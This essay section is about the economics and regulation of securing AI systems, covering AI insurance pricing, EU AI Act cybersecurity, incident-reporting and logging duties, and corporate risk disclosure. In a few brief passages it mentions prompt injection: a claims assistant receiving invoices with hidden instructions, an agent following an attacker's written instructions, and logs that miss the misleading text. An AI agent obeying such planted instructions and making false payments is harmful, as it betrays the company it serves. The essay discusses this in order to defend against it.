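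Premiums for AI risks can't yet be used to estimate the probability of a loss. Silent cover, where a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, has no separate price. Trout and colleagues describe the specialist policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow, so part of the premium probably pays for the underwriter's uncertainty. Past claims would be a weak guide even if there were more of them, because the length of tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. Some underwriters may not have calculated a probability. John Elbl of the risk-modelling firm AIR told Risk.net that many of those selling cyber insurance were "not doing any underwriting at all" and just named a price for the amount of cover.

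A flaw in one model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a model supplier's failure for now. But if a policyholder's AI agent followed an attacker's written instructions, it might be impossible to tell whether the rented model or the policyholder's own set-up was at fault, and the policyholder and insurer could end up arguing over whether the policy covers the loss.

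Trout and colleagues propose using the results of regular technical tests to set premiums, much as fire ratings affect the price of property insurance. If underwriters did this, the CISO could ask for two quotes, one for the customer-service agent as it is and one for an agent that can open only the logged-in customer's record. If the second quote were $40,000 lower, the finance chief would have an outside estimate of what the control is worth, from an insurer that would lose money by setting the discount too high.

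### What the law requires

A legal duty changes the finance chief's calculation. Suppose the hypothetical insurer sells health policies in the European Union and its pricing model adds $3 million a year to profits. If the law forbids using the model without a control that costs $400,000, the finance chief can compare those two figures without considering the likelihood of an attack. Once the duty takes effect, the company also can no longer wait for better evidence. This may be why several of the executives Moore and colleagues interviewed found legal requirements the surest way to get a project approved.

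Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this must include measures against data poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that fail in their main duties, so a company can calculate the largest fine it could face for such a failure.

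Pustozerova and colleagues set out when the rules apply, after amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed some of them.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Report serious incidents that involve high-risk systems (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including Article 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the same requirements for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

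A budget request that relies entirely on a legal deadline becomes weaker if the deadline moves. The deadline for Annex III was originally 2 August 2026 but was postponed by 16 months. A CISO who had won money by promising to meet the original date would have had to explain the delay to the board. The finance chief could then sensibly postpone the spending too, although attacks could still come before the new deadline.

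The law also covers only some of the insurer's systems. Annex III includes AI that sets prices or assesses risk for individuals' life and health insurance, so the health pricing model is high-risk. An assistant that processes repair invoices for damaged cars is not listed, even though criminals have already sent invoices with hidden instructions. If the CISO's budget is based on the Act, the insurer may protect the pricing model and leave the claims assistant as it is.

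Incident reporting has a similar gap. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, grave harm to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. Providers are the companies that develop these systems, or have them developed, and offer or use them under their own name. The reports may eventually help underwriters and security teams estimate how often such harm occurs, but they will omit many attacks, such as one that leads to a false payment for a dented car.

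The nearest equivalent in the United States is NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025. It is voluntary, so a board can ignore it without breaking any law.

Voluntary standards can become legal requirements over time. Trout and colleagues describe how US insurance companies founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity. Laws, building codes and courts later referred to its standards. In 1996 the organisation introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparks, and three years later the national electrical code required them. House fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, although other improvements may have contributed.

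### When a duty buys paperwork

The rule about electrical sparks required builders to install a device that engineers could test. "Appropriate" cybersecurity for an AI system is much harder to check, so a company may spend its money on whatever is easiest to show an auditor. The insurer could spend its compliance money on testing the pricing model or on a long risk assessment by consultants. The assessment is safer for a manager who worries about the audit, because testers may find a weakness that the company then has to fix.

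Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act require logging throughout a high-risk system's life, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. But as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, the rules do not specify what to record about an agent's use of tools or changes to its memory. A company could therefore comply and still learn little about an attack, because its logs might not include the text that misled its agent.

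Company reports offer some evidence of how much more companies can say about AI risks than they do to protect against them. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900 for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks.

| What the company acknowledged | Largest 100 | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
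|---|---|---|
| At least one AI risk | 68% | 38% |
| Use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons | 35% | 16.1% |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 15% | 2.4% |

The largest companies were more than twice as likely to mention attackers who use AI as they were to mention weaknesses in AI systems. The 2.4% estimate is uncertain because it implies that only one of the 100 randomly chosen companies mentioned such weaknesses. Still, it suggests that investors are not putting much pressure on most CISOs' boards to discuss them.

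Saeri and colleagues note that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose a risk for the sake of appearances. Adding a sentence to an annual report warning that AI systems may be vulnerable to attack takes almost no effort. Among the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one measure against AI risks, but rarely in enough detail for the researchers to tell which risk it addressed.

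Compulsory disclosure can still change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the UK required them to report the figures. Emissions are easier to compare than security, however, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every company. Boards could improve a count of AI policies or completed training courses without making any system harder to attack.

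Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. The insurer's CISO could use that format in reports to the board before any law requires it. An entry for forged invoices would list the claims assistant, the daily payment limit meant to contain the damage, and the date and result of the last attempt to get past that limit. If no attempt were recorded, the board would know to fund a test next.
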